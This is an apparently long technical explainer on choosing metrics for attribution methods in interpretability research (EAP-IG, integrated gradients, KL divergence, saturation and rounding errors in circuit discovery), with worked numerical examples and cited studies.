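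A small example has two components whose activations go from 0 to 1 as the input moves from corrupted to clean. The first follows $a = \alpha$, the second $b = \alpha^2$, and the metric is their product $ab$, which rises from 0 to 1. With the signs set for restoring clean activations, and with many steps, the scores are:

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
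| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients on the activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

EAP-IG's scores miss the total by a sixth. They also violate symmetry, because they differ between two components that play the same role in $ab$ and have equal values at both endpoints. Conductance violates symmetry too, because blending the inputs changes the two activations at different rates. The method in the last row blends the activations directly and satisfies both axioms. Mueller and colleagues call the corresponding version of EAP-IG "EAP-IG-activations", which has to repeat the interpolation for each layer.

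EAP-IG can even violate sensitivity. For example, if the only component has activation $a = \alpha^2$ and the slope of the metric with respect to $a$ is $\alpha - \tfrac12$, the slope averages to zero as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The component's score is therefore zero, although the metric rises by 1/6.

Adding up EAP-IG scores over a whole model would not give the total change in the metric, even with an exact formula. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove completeness for one hidden layer at a time. When one head affects the output only through a later head, each can account for the entire effect, so adding their scores counts it twice. The heads in a single transformer layer do not carry the whole effect either, because the residual stream bypasses them.

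It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared attribution scores with the drop in a class's logit when they disabled one filter of an image classifier. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation, which does not satisfy completeness. They discount this result because disabling filters one at a time resembles computing a gradient, but the test is relevant to anyone who wants to predict the effect of patching one component at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues predicted the effect of resetting a tenth of a layer's neurons in a classifier of handwritten digits. The error was almost the same for conductance and gradient times difference, at 255.5 and 255.3 in the second layer. Their metric was a logit minus the average logit, which they chose to avoid saturation at the softmax. They warn that gradient times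 difference will usually do worse elsewhere.

### One method, several functions

Every axiom in the list is about a method applied to some function $F$. Changing the metric changes $F$, and therefore what each axiom requires of the scores. The earlier three-token model, whose clean logits are (6, 2, 0), illustrates this for completeness. Suppose the corrupted prompt gives (2, 6, 0), so that the foil has the highest logit.

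| Metric | Corrupted | Clean | Total for the scores to add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct token | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Logit difference | −4 | 4 | +8 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.980 | +0.962 |
| Probability difference | −0.962 | 0.962 | +1.923 |
| Log-probability | −4.021 | −0.021 | +4.000 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 3.847 | 0 | −3.847 |

For the logit difference, the probability difference and the log-probability, a positive score means that restoring the component's clean activation favours the correct answer over the foil or over other tokens in general. KL divergence measures only how far the output is from the clean output, so a negative score means that restoring the component brings the two closer. If the clean answer is wrong, the components with the most negative scores help reproduce the mistake.

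KL divergence also gives helpful and harmful components the same sign when they are removed from the clean run. The component in the earlier example adds 2 to the correct logit, and removing it raises the divergence from 0 to 0.082. Removing a component that subtracts 2 changes the logits to (8, 2, 0) and raises the divergence from 0 to 0.023. The logit difference falls by 2 in the first case and rises by 2 in the second.

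Linearity means that scores for some metrics can be computed from scores for others. The logit difference is one logit minus another, so a component's logit-difference score is its score for the correct token's logit minus its score for the foil's. This holds for gradient times difference, integrated gradients, EAP-IG and exact patching, and a researcher who has stored the scores for each logit can change the foil without rerunning the method. Likewise, a probability-difference score is the difference between two probability scores. A component's KL score is the negative of the average of its log-probability scores over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the clean probabilities, because the rest of the divergence is constant.

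Knowing the integrated-gradients scores for every logit is not enough to work out the scores for a probability, because the softmax is not linear. The formula in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* relates logit scores to probability scores only at a single point, because its weights are the model's current probabilities.

Which components count as dummies also depends on the metric. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally is a dummy for the logit difference between them, so it must score 0. It is not a dummy for the probability of "Mary", and if it is the only thing that differs between the two runs, sensitivity requires a non-zero score.

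### Two networks with the same probabilities

Implementation invariance does not formally rule out raw logits as a metric. The axiom requires equal attributions only for networks that compute the same function $F$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it changes $F$ if $F$ is a raw logit. Integrated gradients on a raw logit can therefore satisfy the axiom and still give different scores to two models that behave identically on every input.

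In a language model, this freedom lies in the final matrix, which holds one vector $w_t$ per token. The logit of token $t$ is $w_t \cdot h$, where $h$ is the rescaled residual stream. Adding a vector $r$ to every $w_t$ adds $r \cdot h$ to every logit. This amount varies with the input but cancels in the softmax, so the loss is the same for every $r$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_t$ is $(q_t - 1)h$ for the correct token and $q_t h$ for the others. These gradients sum to zero, so plain gradient descent on this matrix never changes the average of the vectors. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* similarly observes that further training would not change the connection added to its image classifier.

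Comparing two prompts cancels an offset in $F(x) - F(x')$ only if the offset is the same on both. In the three-token model, adding 10 to every corrupted logit changes them from (2, 6, 0) to (12, 16, 10) but leaves the probabilities the same. The correct token's logit would then be 12 on the corrupted prompt and 6 on the clean one, so the scores would have to add up to −6 instead of +4. Every other total in the table would stay the same.

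Methods that distribute the value of a logit without subtracting its value on a second prompt are affected even by a constant added to every logit. Shifting the logits from (6, 2, 0) to (−94, −98, −100) doesn't change the probabilities, but such a method then has −94 to distribute instead of 6. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) pass credit for a token's logit backwards through a transformer after a single forward pass. They first subtract the average $w_t$ over the vocabulary to remove the offset. By linearity, a component's raw score minus its corrected score equals its score for the average logit. Computing that score separately shows how much of a raw-logit attribution comes from the offset.

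Heatmaps made from logit gradients often look sensible, even though those gradients can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation based on the fact that a classifier's logits also define an implicit model of what the inputs of each class look like, since $e^{z_i}$ can serve as an unnormalised density of images of class $i$. Shifting all the logits equally changes this implicit model but not the classification. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an extra term that brought the implicit model closer to the real images. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, while making the match worse had the opposite effect. The extra term lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. A convincing heatmap from a raw logit may therefore reflect what the network has learned about images in general more than how it distinguishes classes.

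The same concern applies to tests of attribution methods. One common test deletes pixels and records how much the output changes. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring that change in probability or accuracy, because a change in the logit depends on the same arbitrary offset as the attribution scores being tested.

### Before or after the softmax

Researchers working on image classifiers have debated the choice of metric for years, usually between the logit of a class and its probability. Lerma and Lucas argue for probabilities in general, because the training loss compares probabilities with targets. The probability of the right class is enough to determine that loss, whereas its logit determines the loss only in combination with the other logits. A network's designer could still regard the logits as the intended output and the softmax as a convenience for the reader. Lerma and Lucas make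 an exception for methods that use a single gradient, such as Grad-CAM, because the gradient of the probability can vanish when the probability is near 1. They recommend probabilities for path methods such as integrated gradients, which suffer less from this problem.

Even researchers who worked on integrated gradients have used different metrics. Sundararajan and colleagues define $F$ as a function with values between 0 and 1 and attribute the probabilities of output words in a translation model. A year later, Dhamdhere and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, define $F$ the same way but compute conductance for the score before the softmax.

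*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and its relatives tend to do better with probabilities and integration-based methods with logits, the reverse of what Lerma and Lucas advise. Results for methods that use plain gradients fluctuated. The two papers use different standards. Lerma and Lucas want scores that depend only on what the network outputs, whereas a benchmark measures how well heatmaps locate the right part of the image.

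*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which scores the components of language models, attributes the logit rather than the softmax probability, both to avoid vanishing gradients and because any error made at the softmax would spread back through the whole network. The paper accepts that its method therefore misses suppressive mechanisms such as the negative heads in the IOI circuit. Logit-based metrics can still detect these heads, since Wang and colleagues measured their effects with the logit difference.

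The logit difference avoids the main objections to raw logits and to probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it, and its gradient doesn't vanish when the softmax saturates. However, it requires choosing a foil, the alternative output to compare against.

### What the axioms leave open

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness for a logit, a logit difference, a probability, a log-probability and a KL divergence, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one of these metrics over another. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. They organise the methods by five choices, including the baseline and the path but not the metric, which their notation fixes as the logit of the target class. Nguyen, however, holds that a researcher must specify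 the score before an attribution has a meaning, along with the output under study, what stays fixed, how the model generates text and which features may receive credit.

One could add an axiom about the metric, for instance that it must depend only on the output probabilities. That would exclude the raw logit but still allow metrics that give the same component different scores. For the imaginary head that promotes both names, the integrated gradients score is 0 under the logit difference and 0.22 under the probability of "Mary". Both scores satisfy completeness, and each equals the exact effect of adding the head on its metric.

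## Why is the gradient of a divergence zero at the model's own output?

KL divergence satisfies the same axioms as the other smooth metrics, yet attribution patching from the clean run gives every component a KL score of exactly 0. On the clean run, the model's output equals the reference output, so the divergence is 0, its lowest possible value. A smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum, so the score is 0 no matter how a patch would change the logits. This *flat minimum* comes from the metric alone, so it appears for every model, prompt and component.

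If the output probabilities $q_i$ change by small amounts $dq_i$ while the clean probabilities $p_i$ stay fixed, the divergence changes to first order by $-\sum_i p_i\, dq_i/q_i$. At the clean run $q_i = p_i$, so this becomes $-\sum_i dq_i$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), which concerns deleting whole layers from language models, gives this proof. In the three-token model with clean logits (6, 2, 0), removing the component that adds 2 to the correct logit changes the log-probabilities to first order by −0.041 for the correct token and +1.959 for each of the other two. Weighted by the clean probabilities, 0.9796 for the correct token and 0.0204 for the other two combined, the decrease and the increase are both 0.040, so they cancel.

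Other smooth measures of distance from the clean output also have zero gradient there, including the KL divergence with its arguments swapped and the squared distance between logits. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, has a kink at the clean output, so its gradient is undefined there.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. The paper prefers KL to task metrics such as the logit difference because a search can over-optimise a task metric and return a circuit that performs the task more strongly than the full model does. ACDC measures each effect by running the model, so a zero gradient doesn't affect it. Syed and colleagues replaced those runs with gradients, so they had to use task metrics instead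 of KL.

### Taking the gradient somewhere else

The KL gradient, $q - p$, is zero only if the run produces the reference output. This makes the metric useless on the clean run, but a corrupted prompt normally produces a different output. With the three-token model's corrupted logits of (2, 6, 0), the gradient is about (−0.962, +0.962, 0). Restoring a component that adds 2 to the correct logit has an estimated effect of $-0.962 \times 2 = -1.92$ on the divergence, which is within 4% of the true change of −1.85.

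Nanda's version of attribution patching takes the gradient on the corrupted run, so it could have used KL. But switching to that run means estimating the effect of restoring a component instead of the effect of corrupting it.

Hanna and colleagues kept the clean-to-corrupted direction. Their method, EAP-IG, computes gradients at blends of the two prompts, where the KL gradient is not zero. *Beyond Patching* notes that combining EAP-IG with KL suits open-ended tasks, which have no contrasting pair of answer tokens, and that researchers often use KL to evaluate the finished circuit too.

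However, EAP-IG does not recover the true KL effect of patching one component, even when everything before the softmax is linear. Let $v$ be the logit change from corrupting one component and $d$ the change from corrupting all of them. At a blend, the logits have already moved part of the way along $d$, so the gradient there also depends on the logit changes from the other components. For small changes and many blends, the EAP-IG score is half the covariance of $v$ and $d$ over tokens, with each token weighted by its clean probability, while the true effect is half the variance of $v$ under the same weights.

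Take the clean logits (6, 2, 0) and corrupted logits (2, 6, 0) again, and suppose that the components' separate contributions add up to the total change. With five blends, two possible components get these scores:

| Effect of corrupting the component | True KL change when it is patched alone | EAP-IG score with KL |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the correct logit by 2 | +0.082 | +0.773 |
| Raises the correct logit by 2 | +0.023 | −0.773 |

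The first score is more than nine times the true effect, and the second has the wrong sign. The method is still working correctly, because integrated gradients divide up the divergence of 3.85 caused by corrupting everything. The first component adds to that divergence and the second reduces it.

*Beyond Patching* says that KL hides the direction of an effect because it penalizes every shift in probability equally. It warns that EAP-IG with KL can therefore leave out important negative components. In the example, exact patching loses the direction, because it gives both components a positive effect. But EAP-IG gives them scores of opposite sign and equal size, so they tie when ranked by absolute score.

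### The second-order term

Instead of moving the gradient, one can stay at the clean run and compute the next term of the Taylor series. For a logit change $d$ from any patch,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac12\, d^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)\, d .$$

The matrix in the middle is the Fisher information of the softmax, and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the clean probabilities on its diagonal. Multiplying out gives the variance term from the earlier comparison of metrics. For $d = (-2, 0, 0)$, this term is $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 0.9796 \times 0.0204 \approx 0.040$, while the true divergence is 0.082.

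For $d = (+2, 0, 0)$, the true divergence is 0.023, but the estimate is still 0.040 because squaring removes the sign. The estimate is therefore half the true value in the first case and nearly twice the true value in the second. The third-order term accounts for most of the difference between the two true values, adding 0.026 in the first case and subtracting 0.026 in the second. A second-order score gives the same value to two components whose true effects differ by a factor of 3.6.

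The same choice arose in earlier work on image classifiers. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) looks for the small change to an input that most alters a classifier's output distribution, and trains the classifier to resist it. A linear approximation cannot find this change because the divergence's gradient is zero when the input is unchanged. The method therefore uses the second-order approximation, in which the direction that most increases the divergence is the dominant eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives.

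To score a component, one needs the second derivatives with respect to its activation rather than the logits. For a general metric $m$ these have two parts:

$$H = J^{\top}\,\big(\nabla_z^2 m\big)\,J \;+\; \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\, \nabla_a^2 z_i .$$

The first part comes from the curvature of the metric, and the second from the curvature of the layers between the component and the logits. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a method for measuring how much each input token influences a prediction, points out that the second part vanishes for KL at the unperturbed input, because every $\partial m/\partial z_i$ is zero there. The exact second derivatives then need only the first-order Jacobian $J$. The logit difference has zero curvature, so the second-order error of attribution patching for that metric comes entirely from the curvature of the later layers.

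Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching by adding $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the activation change. They compute the product $H\delta$ without building the matrix $H$. For KL on the clean run, this correction would be the whole estimate. But each component needs its own product, because a single product for all of them would mix in their interactions. These extra products use up much of the computation that attribution patching saves over exact patching.

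The Fisher matrix offers a cheaper route. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* writes it as an average over tokens $y$ drawn from the model's own output distribution, and in the notation of attribution patching this gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\big(\delta \cdot \nabla_a \log p(y)\big)^2\Big].$$

The quantity in parentheses is the ordinary attribution patching score for the log-probability of token $y$. One could therefore estimate the effect of every component at once by sampling tokens, running one backward pass for each, and averaging the squared scores. This sampling is unreliable when the model is confident. In the three-token example, 98% of the average comes from two tokens that the model outputs only 2% of the time together, so a small sample would usually miss them and give an estimate far too low.

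Second-order estimates can rank small effects very well. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested them on Pythia-410M with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. The experiment switched off one feature at a time at layer 12, in 303 trials, and compared the second-order prediction with the exact KL over the full vocabulary. The rank correlation was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for ranking features by how active they were. This shows that the estimates put the effects in nearly the right order, but not that they got the sizes right. Switching off one feature is also a smaller change than corrupting a whole attention head, and the approximation gets worse for larger changes, as the three-token example shows.

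### The same flatness in the training loss

First-order scores for the loss generally don't vanish on a single prompt, unlike those for a divergence at the model's own output. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $q - e_c$, which is zero only if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1. But training pushes the model towards a minimum of its average loss, and one common score does vanish when averaged over the training data.

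The score is gradient times activation, which (with a minus sign) estimates the effect of setting a component's output to zero. Suppose the component computes $a = Wh$, where $h$ is its input and $W$ a matrix of trained weights. Attention heads and MLP layers both end in a multiplication of this kind. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$ on one training example. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i h_j$. If training has reached a stationary point, where the average gradient for every weight is zero, then $\mathbb{E}[g_i h_j] = 0$ for all $i$ and $j$. The average score is therefore

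$$\mathbb{E}[g \cdot a] = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}[g_i h_j] = 0 .$$

If making the component's output slightly larger or smaller could reduce the average loss, training would already have scaled $W$ to do so. A trained bias term doesn't change the result, because its stationarity condition makes $\mathbb{E}[g]$ zero.

Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, and A is correct in 75% of the training examples. The model's only component is one trained weight, which equals the logit difference in favour of A on every example. Training sets the weight to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so the model gives A a probability of 75%. Removing the component gives each answer a probability of 50%.

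| Change in the loss on removal | A correct (75% of examples) | B correct (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change | +0.405 | −0.693 | +0.131 |
| First-order estimate | +0.275 | −0.824 | 0 |
| First and second order together | +0.388 | −0.711 | +0.113 |
| Absolute value of the first-order estimate | 0.275 | 0.824 | 0.412 |

The component is the only thing the model has learned, and its average signed score is zero. The scores on individual examples are far from zero and have the right signs, but they cancel in the average. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation but gives a number three times as large as the true average change. The second-order term recovers most of the true average change.

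Weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in most training recipes, prevents the cancellation. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the loss changes the stationarity condition to $\mathbb{E}[g_i h_j] = -\lambda W_{ij}$ and the average score to $-\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$. This average depends only on the size of the component's weights, so it gives no other information about what the component does.

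The result also has limits in circuit discovery. Training stops before the average gradient is exactly zero, and the gradients need not cancel over a set of IOI prompts, which is a tiny and unusual sample of text. Patching in activations $a'$ from a corrupted prompt gives the score $g \cdot a' - g \cdot a$, and stationarity removes only the second term. Training also does not minimise the logit difference, so its gradients need not cancel.

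### How pruning research dealt with flat losses

Researchers who remove parts of trained networks to make them smaller ran into this problem more than thirty years ago. They tried to solve it by changing the metric, using second derivatives, and taking absolute values.

Mozer and Smolensky (1989), in *Skeletonization*, estimated the effect of removing a unit by multiplying its output by a hypothetical coefficient equal to 1 and taking the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient, which is gradient times activation. They trained their networks on squared error, but found that it measured relevance poorly because its slope shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target. For scoring, they switched to the absolute difference between output and target, whose slope has the same size however small the error is.

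One of Mozer and Smolensky's tests used a network with four binary inputs. It had to switch on when the first two inputs were on (the rule), or when all four were off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule and another the exception. By their count, the rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 cases. Over 100 training runs, the average relevance measured with absolute error was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the averages were 0.029 and 0.033, which reverses the order. The network always learned the exception last, so its remaining error was largest there, and that one case dominated the squared-error score.

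Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, kept the training loss and used its second derivatives. They assumed that training had converged, so they dropped the first-order term as zero. They also ignored interactions between weights and scored each weight $u_k$ by $\tfrac12 h_{kk} u_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. On a network of about 2,600 parameters that read handwritten digits, the sum of these scores predicted the rise in the loss well until they had deleted about 800 parameters. Beyond that, the interactions and higher-order terms became too large to ignore. Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) also uses second derivatives, and it adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion.

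Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, returned to the first-order term. They accepted that gradient times activation averages to zero in a trained network, but observed that this score still varies from image to image. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. They therefore took the absolute value of each image's score before averaging.

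To test this, they removed each feature map (a channel of an image network) in turn, measured the absolute change in the loss, and compared the resulting ranking with those from the faster estimates. In a VGG-16 network retrained to recognise bird species, the rank correlation within layers was 0.73 for the absolute first-order score and 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage. The absolute score had no such advantage on ImageNet, a much larger set of images, where both methods reached 0.58 within layers. Across layers, Optimal Brain Damage reached 0.72, while the absolute score reached only 0.55 even after rescaling each layer. Scoring the network took 30 times as long with their implementation of Optimal Brain Damage as with the absolute score.

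Those results support using absolute values to choose what to prune. The absolute score measures how strongly a component affects the loss on individual examples, whether or not those effects cancel. As the example with answers A and B shows, it does not estimate the average change in the loss.

### Rounding errors in small divergences

Exact patching avoids the zero gradient, but a small KL divergence is still hard to compute accurately, for the same reason. Near the clean output, the first-order changes cancel and leave only a second-order remainder, and a computer has to do this cancellation with rounded numbers. Suppose a patch lowers the correct logit in the three-token model by 0.001 instead of 2. The usual formula then adds a term of about $+2\times10^{-5}$ for the correct token and terms totalling about $-2\times10^{-5}$ for the others. The true divergence is $1.0\times10^{-8}$, so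 rounding errors in the log-probabilities can be as large as the divergence itself.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks. Users had reported negative KL values for years and were usually told to replace them with zero. That hides the negative values but leaves positive ones that are just as wrong.

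Rounding error also affects the gradient. PyTorch computes $q - p$ from two separately rounded sets of probabilities, so the result can be non-zero even when the distributions are identical. Yang and colleagues made exact copies of a network and trained them to match the original, using only the KL loss. The correct gradient is zero, so the copies should not have changed. In 32-bit arithmetic, the false gradient had a length of only about $5\times10^{-8}$, but Adam, a common training algorithm, scales such gradients up to full-sized steps. After 300 steps at the highest learning rate, the copies' top predictions differed from the original's on 31 to 47% of inputs, depending on the vocabulary. Ranking components by score also discards the scale, so attribution patching with KL on the clean run could return a ranking made entirely of rounding error when every score should be zero.

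For circuit discovery, Yang and colleagues used an existing library, auto-circuit, to score edges by exact patching, corrupting one edge at a time. They compared the library's KL score with the divergence computed from the same logits in 64-bit arithmetic, and counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off. They tested 32-bit numbers and two 16-bit formats that save memory, FP16 and BF16. The tasks were IOI, predicting a war's final year (greater-than), and completing Python documentation (docstring).

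| Task and model | Number format | Wrong scores | Negative scores | Rank correlation with reference | Top 1,000 edges recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 32-bit | 19.3% | 1,449 | 1.00 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 81.4% | 3 | 0.74 | 96.3% |
| | BF16 | 2.5% | 3 | 0.99 | 84.9% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 32-bit | 45.8% | 3,271 | 0.97 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 6.8% | 2 | 0.95 | 69.8% |
| Docstring, 4-layer model | 32-bit | 2.4% | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
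| | FP16 | 54.2% | 10 | 0.98 | 95.9% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 32-bit | 58.8% | 4,401 | 0.94 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 81.1% | 338 | 0.47 | 37.5% |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual setting, the errors are common but mostly harmless. In the GPT-2 models, they fall on edges with scores below about $10^{-6}$ and don't change which 1,000 edges score highest in any task. A threshold of $10^{-6}$ misclassifies 84 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small and about two dozen in each of the other two GPT-2 settings, while a threshold of $10^{-4}$ misclassifies none. GPT-2 medium has more wrong scores than GPT-2 small because its individual edges matter less. Its median edge score is $3\times10^{-8}$, compared with $9\times10^{-7}$ in GPT-2 small.

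FP16 can change the circuit. In GPT-2 medium, a threshold of $10^{-4}$ should select 17,192 of the 29,999 edges tested, but the library wrongly includes or excludes 9,829 edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it gives wrong scores to 341 of the 739 edges in Wang and colleagues' published circuit. The share of wrong scores does not predict how badly the ranking is affected. In BF16, only 2.5% of the scores are wrong by the 10% standard, yet 15% of the top 1,000 edges are missing.

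The repair rewrites the formula so that nothing large has to cancel. It starts from the two sets of logits instead of the rounded probabilities, and computes $w_j = \log(p_j/q_j)$ for each token from the differences between them. The divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j q_j\big(w_j e^{w_j} - e^{w_j} + 1\big).$$

Since $q_j e^{w_j} = p_j$, the first part of the sum is the ordinary KL formula, and the rest sums to $-1 + 1 = 0$. No term in the new sum is negative, so the total can't be either. When $w_j$ is small, the code evaluates the bracket with a series to avoid subtracting nearly equal numbers. The gradient becomes $-q_j(e^{w_j} - 1)$, which equals $q_j - p_j$ but evaluates to exactly zero when the logits are identical.

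With this formula, none of the 32-bit edge scores were wrong, and at most 0.02% of the FP16 scores were. The top 1,000 edges matched the reference completely in 32-bit and at least 99.9% in FP16, including on GPT-2 medium. The computation must start from logits. In a separate test on a compressed language model, Yang and colleagues repaired only the KL function and still passed it FP16 probabilities. More than 96% of the tokens were still at least 1% off because the error was already in the probabilities.

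Computing the KL divergence more accurately cannot undo rounding in the model's own forward pass. The reference scores for FP16 were computed from FP16 logits, and on IOI their rank correlation with the 32-bit model's scores was only 0.63 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 in GPT-2 medium. In the full ACDC search, each decision affects the later ones. When Yang and colleagues ran this search on IOI in 16-bit formats, the repaired divergence did not bring the circuits measurably closer to the 32-bit circuit.

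## What happens to the scores when the model is already confident?

The gradient of the KL divergence is zero on every clean run. Probability and log-probability have a milder problem, called *saturation*, in which their gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident in the correct token but never reach exactly zero. Small changes in the logits then hardly affect the metric, although a large change still would.

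Per unit of log-odds (which is the logit difference if there is a single rival), a component's first-order score is $1-q_c$ for the log-probability and $q_c(1-q_c)$ for the probability:

| Probability of the correct token | Logit difference from a single rival | Score under logit difference | Score under log-probability | Score under probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
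| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |

When the probability is near 1, adding about 2.3 to the logit difference cuts both factors to a tenth. The metrics' values also level off. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), which studies classifiers that return sets of possible labels, points out that an input far from the decision boundary and one ten times as far get practically the same softmax score.

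The two metrics differ in the first row because the probability also flattens near 0, while the log-probability does not. For an unlikely token, $1-q_c$ is close to 1, so the log-probability nearly equals the log-odds and rises almost one for one with the token's own logit. The probability is roughly the exponential of the log-odds, so it barely changes when the log-odds are very negative.

This matters when the gradient comes from the corrupted run, where the correct token is usually unlikely. In the three-token model with corrupted logits (2, 6, 0), restoring a component that adds 2 to the correct logit raises the log-probability by 1.89, close to the first-order estimate of 1.96. The probability rises by 0.101, but the first-order estimate is only 0.035.

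### Scores on a single prompt

Within a single prompt, all the scores shrink together, so their ranking stays the same, but a fixed threshold can exclude components. A component that shifts the log-odds by 2 has a log-probability score of 1 when the correct token's probability is 0.5, but only 0.002 when it is 0.999. A threshold of 0.01 keeps the component in the first case and drops it in the second.

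Rounding can also damage the ranking. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes a bug called Softmax Collapse, which occurs in standard code when the correct class has a very large margin over the others. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed probability becomes exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17. This happens at much lower log-odds if the code stores probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, because the largest BF16 number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds up to 1.

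When the model is so confident that $q_c$ rounds to 1, the correct token's entry in the loss gradient, $q_c - 1$, is exactly zero, while the other tokens keep their small positive entries. A component that only raises the correct logit therefore gets a score of 0, but one that lowers another token's logit still gets a non-zero score. Earlier work avoided the problem with different losses, projected gradients or 64-bit arithmetic. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* corrects the softmax and loss functions, which yields accurate gradients in all the number formats.

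### When the patch is large

Small scores would be harmless if the true effects were equally small. To see when they are not, suppose a patch lowers the log-odds of the correct token by $s$. This divides the odds by $e^s$, so the exact change in log-probability and its first-order estimate are

$$\Delta = -\ln\!\big(q_c + (1-q_c)\,e^{s}\big), \qquad \hat\Delta = -(1-q_c)\,s .$$

The true change contains $e^s$ where the estimate contains only $s$. For $s=5$, the values are:

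| Probability before the patch | Estimated change in log-probability | True change | True change divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −4.31 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | −2.76 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.91 | 18 |
| 0.999 | −0.005 | −0.14 | 28 |

The ratio in the last column cannot exceed $(e^s-1)/s$, which is 29 for $s=5$ but only 1.7 for $s=1$. The estimate therefore falls far short only when the model is confident and the patch is large enough to remove much of its margin. Patching a single neuron rarely does this, but patching an important attention head or a whole layer may.

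Exact patching removes this error, but the metric itself can still be flat. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics by layer for a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The log-probability of the correct answer levels off after layer 17. The probability jumps around layer 17 and flattens after layer 18, while the logit difference increases only modestly around layer 17. A metric based on the answer's rank jumps around layer 15 and misses all the other changes. Someone looking only at the probability would conclude that the decisive step happens at layer 17, but the logit difference builds up more gradually.

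The log-probability of the correct answer saturates when little probability remains for all the other tokens together. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as saturating once the correct answer becomes the model's top guess, but in some cases that is too early. On an IOI prompt with the average figures from Wang and colleagues, "Mary" ranks first with a probability of 49%, so its log-probability could still rise by 0.71.

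A researcher can also create saturation by accident, by computing the probability over only the two names. "Mary" then gets 97%, and the log-probability factor falls from 0.51 to 0.03.

Saturation also affects methods that never compute a gradient. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studies language models that return probabilities for a list of permitted answers instead of writing text. Their top probability often exceeds 0.95. In an illustration, two cues in the input support the same answer, and deleting one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

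Delaunay compared probability and log-odds as the metric for KernelSHAP, which deletes many combinations of words and fits a contribution for each word to the resulting outputs. Using log-odds removes the saturation, but it brought no consistent benefit on natural text. On planted rules with a known answer, log-odds were better at recovering pairs of cues when either cue was enough, as in the illustration, but worse when both were needed.

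### Averages over prompts

The shrinkage varies from prompt to prompt, so it can change a ranking of averaged scores. Suppose a data set has two prompts, each with one rival token. The model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 on the first prompt and 0.6 on the second. Removing component A lowers the logit difference by 5 on the first prompt and has no effect on the second. Removing component B lowers it by 1 on the second prompt only. The averages over both prompts are:

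| Metric | A, estimated | A, true | B, estimated | B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Log-probability | −0.025 | −0.453 | −0.200 | −0.262 |
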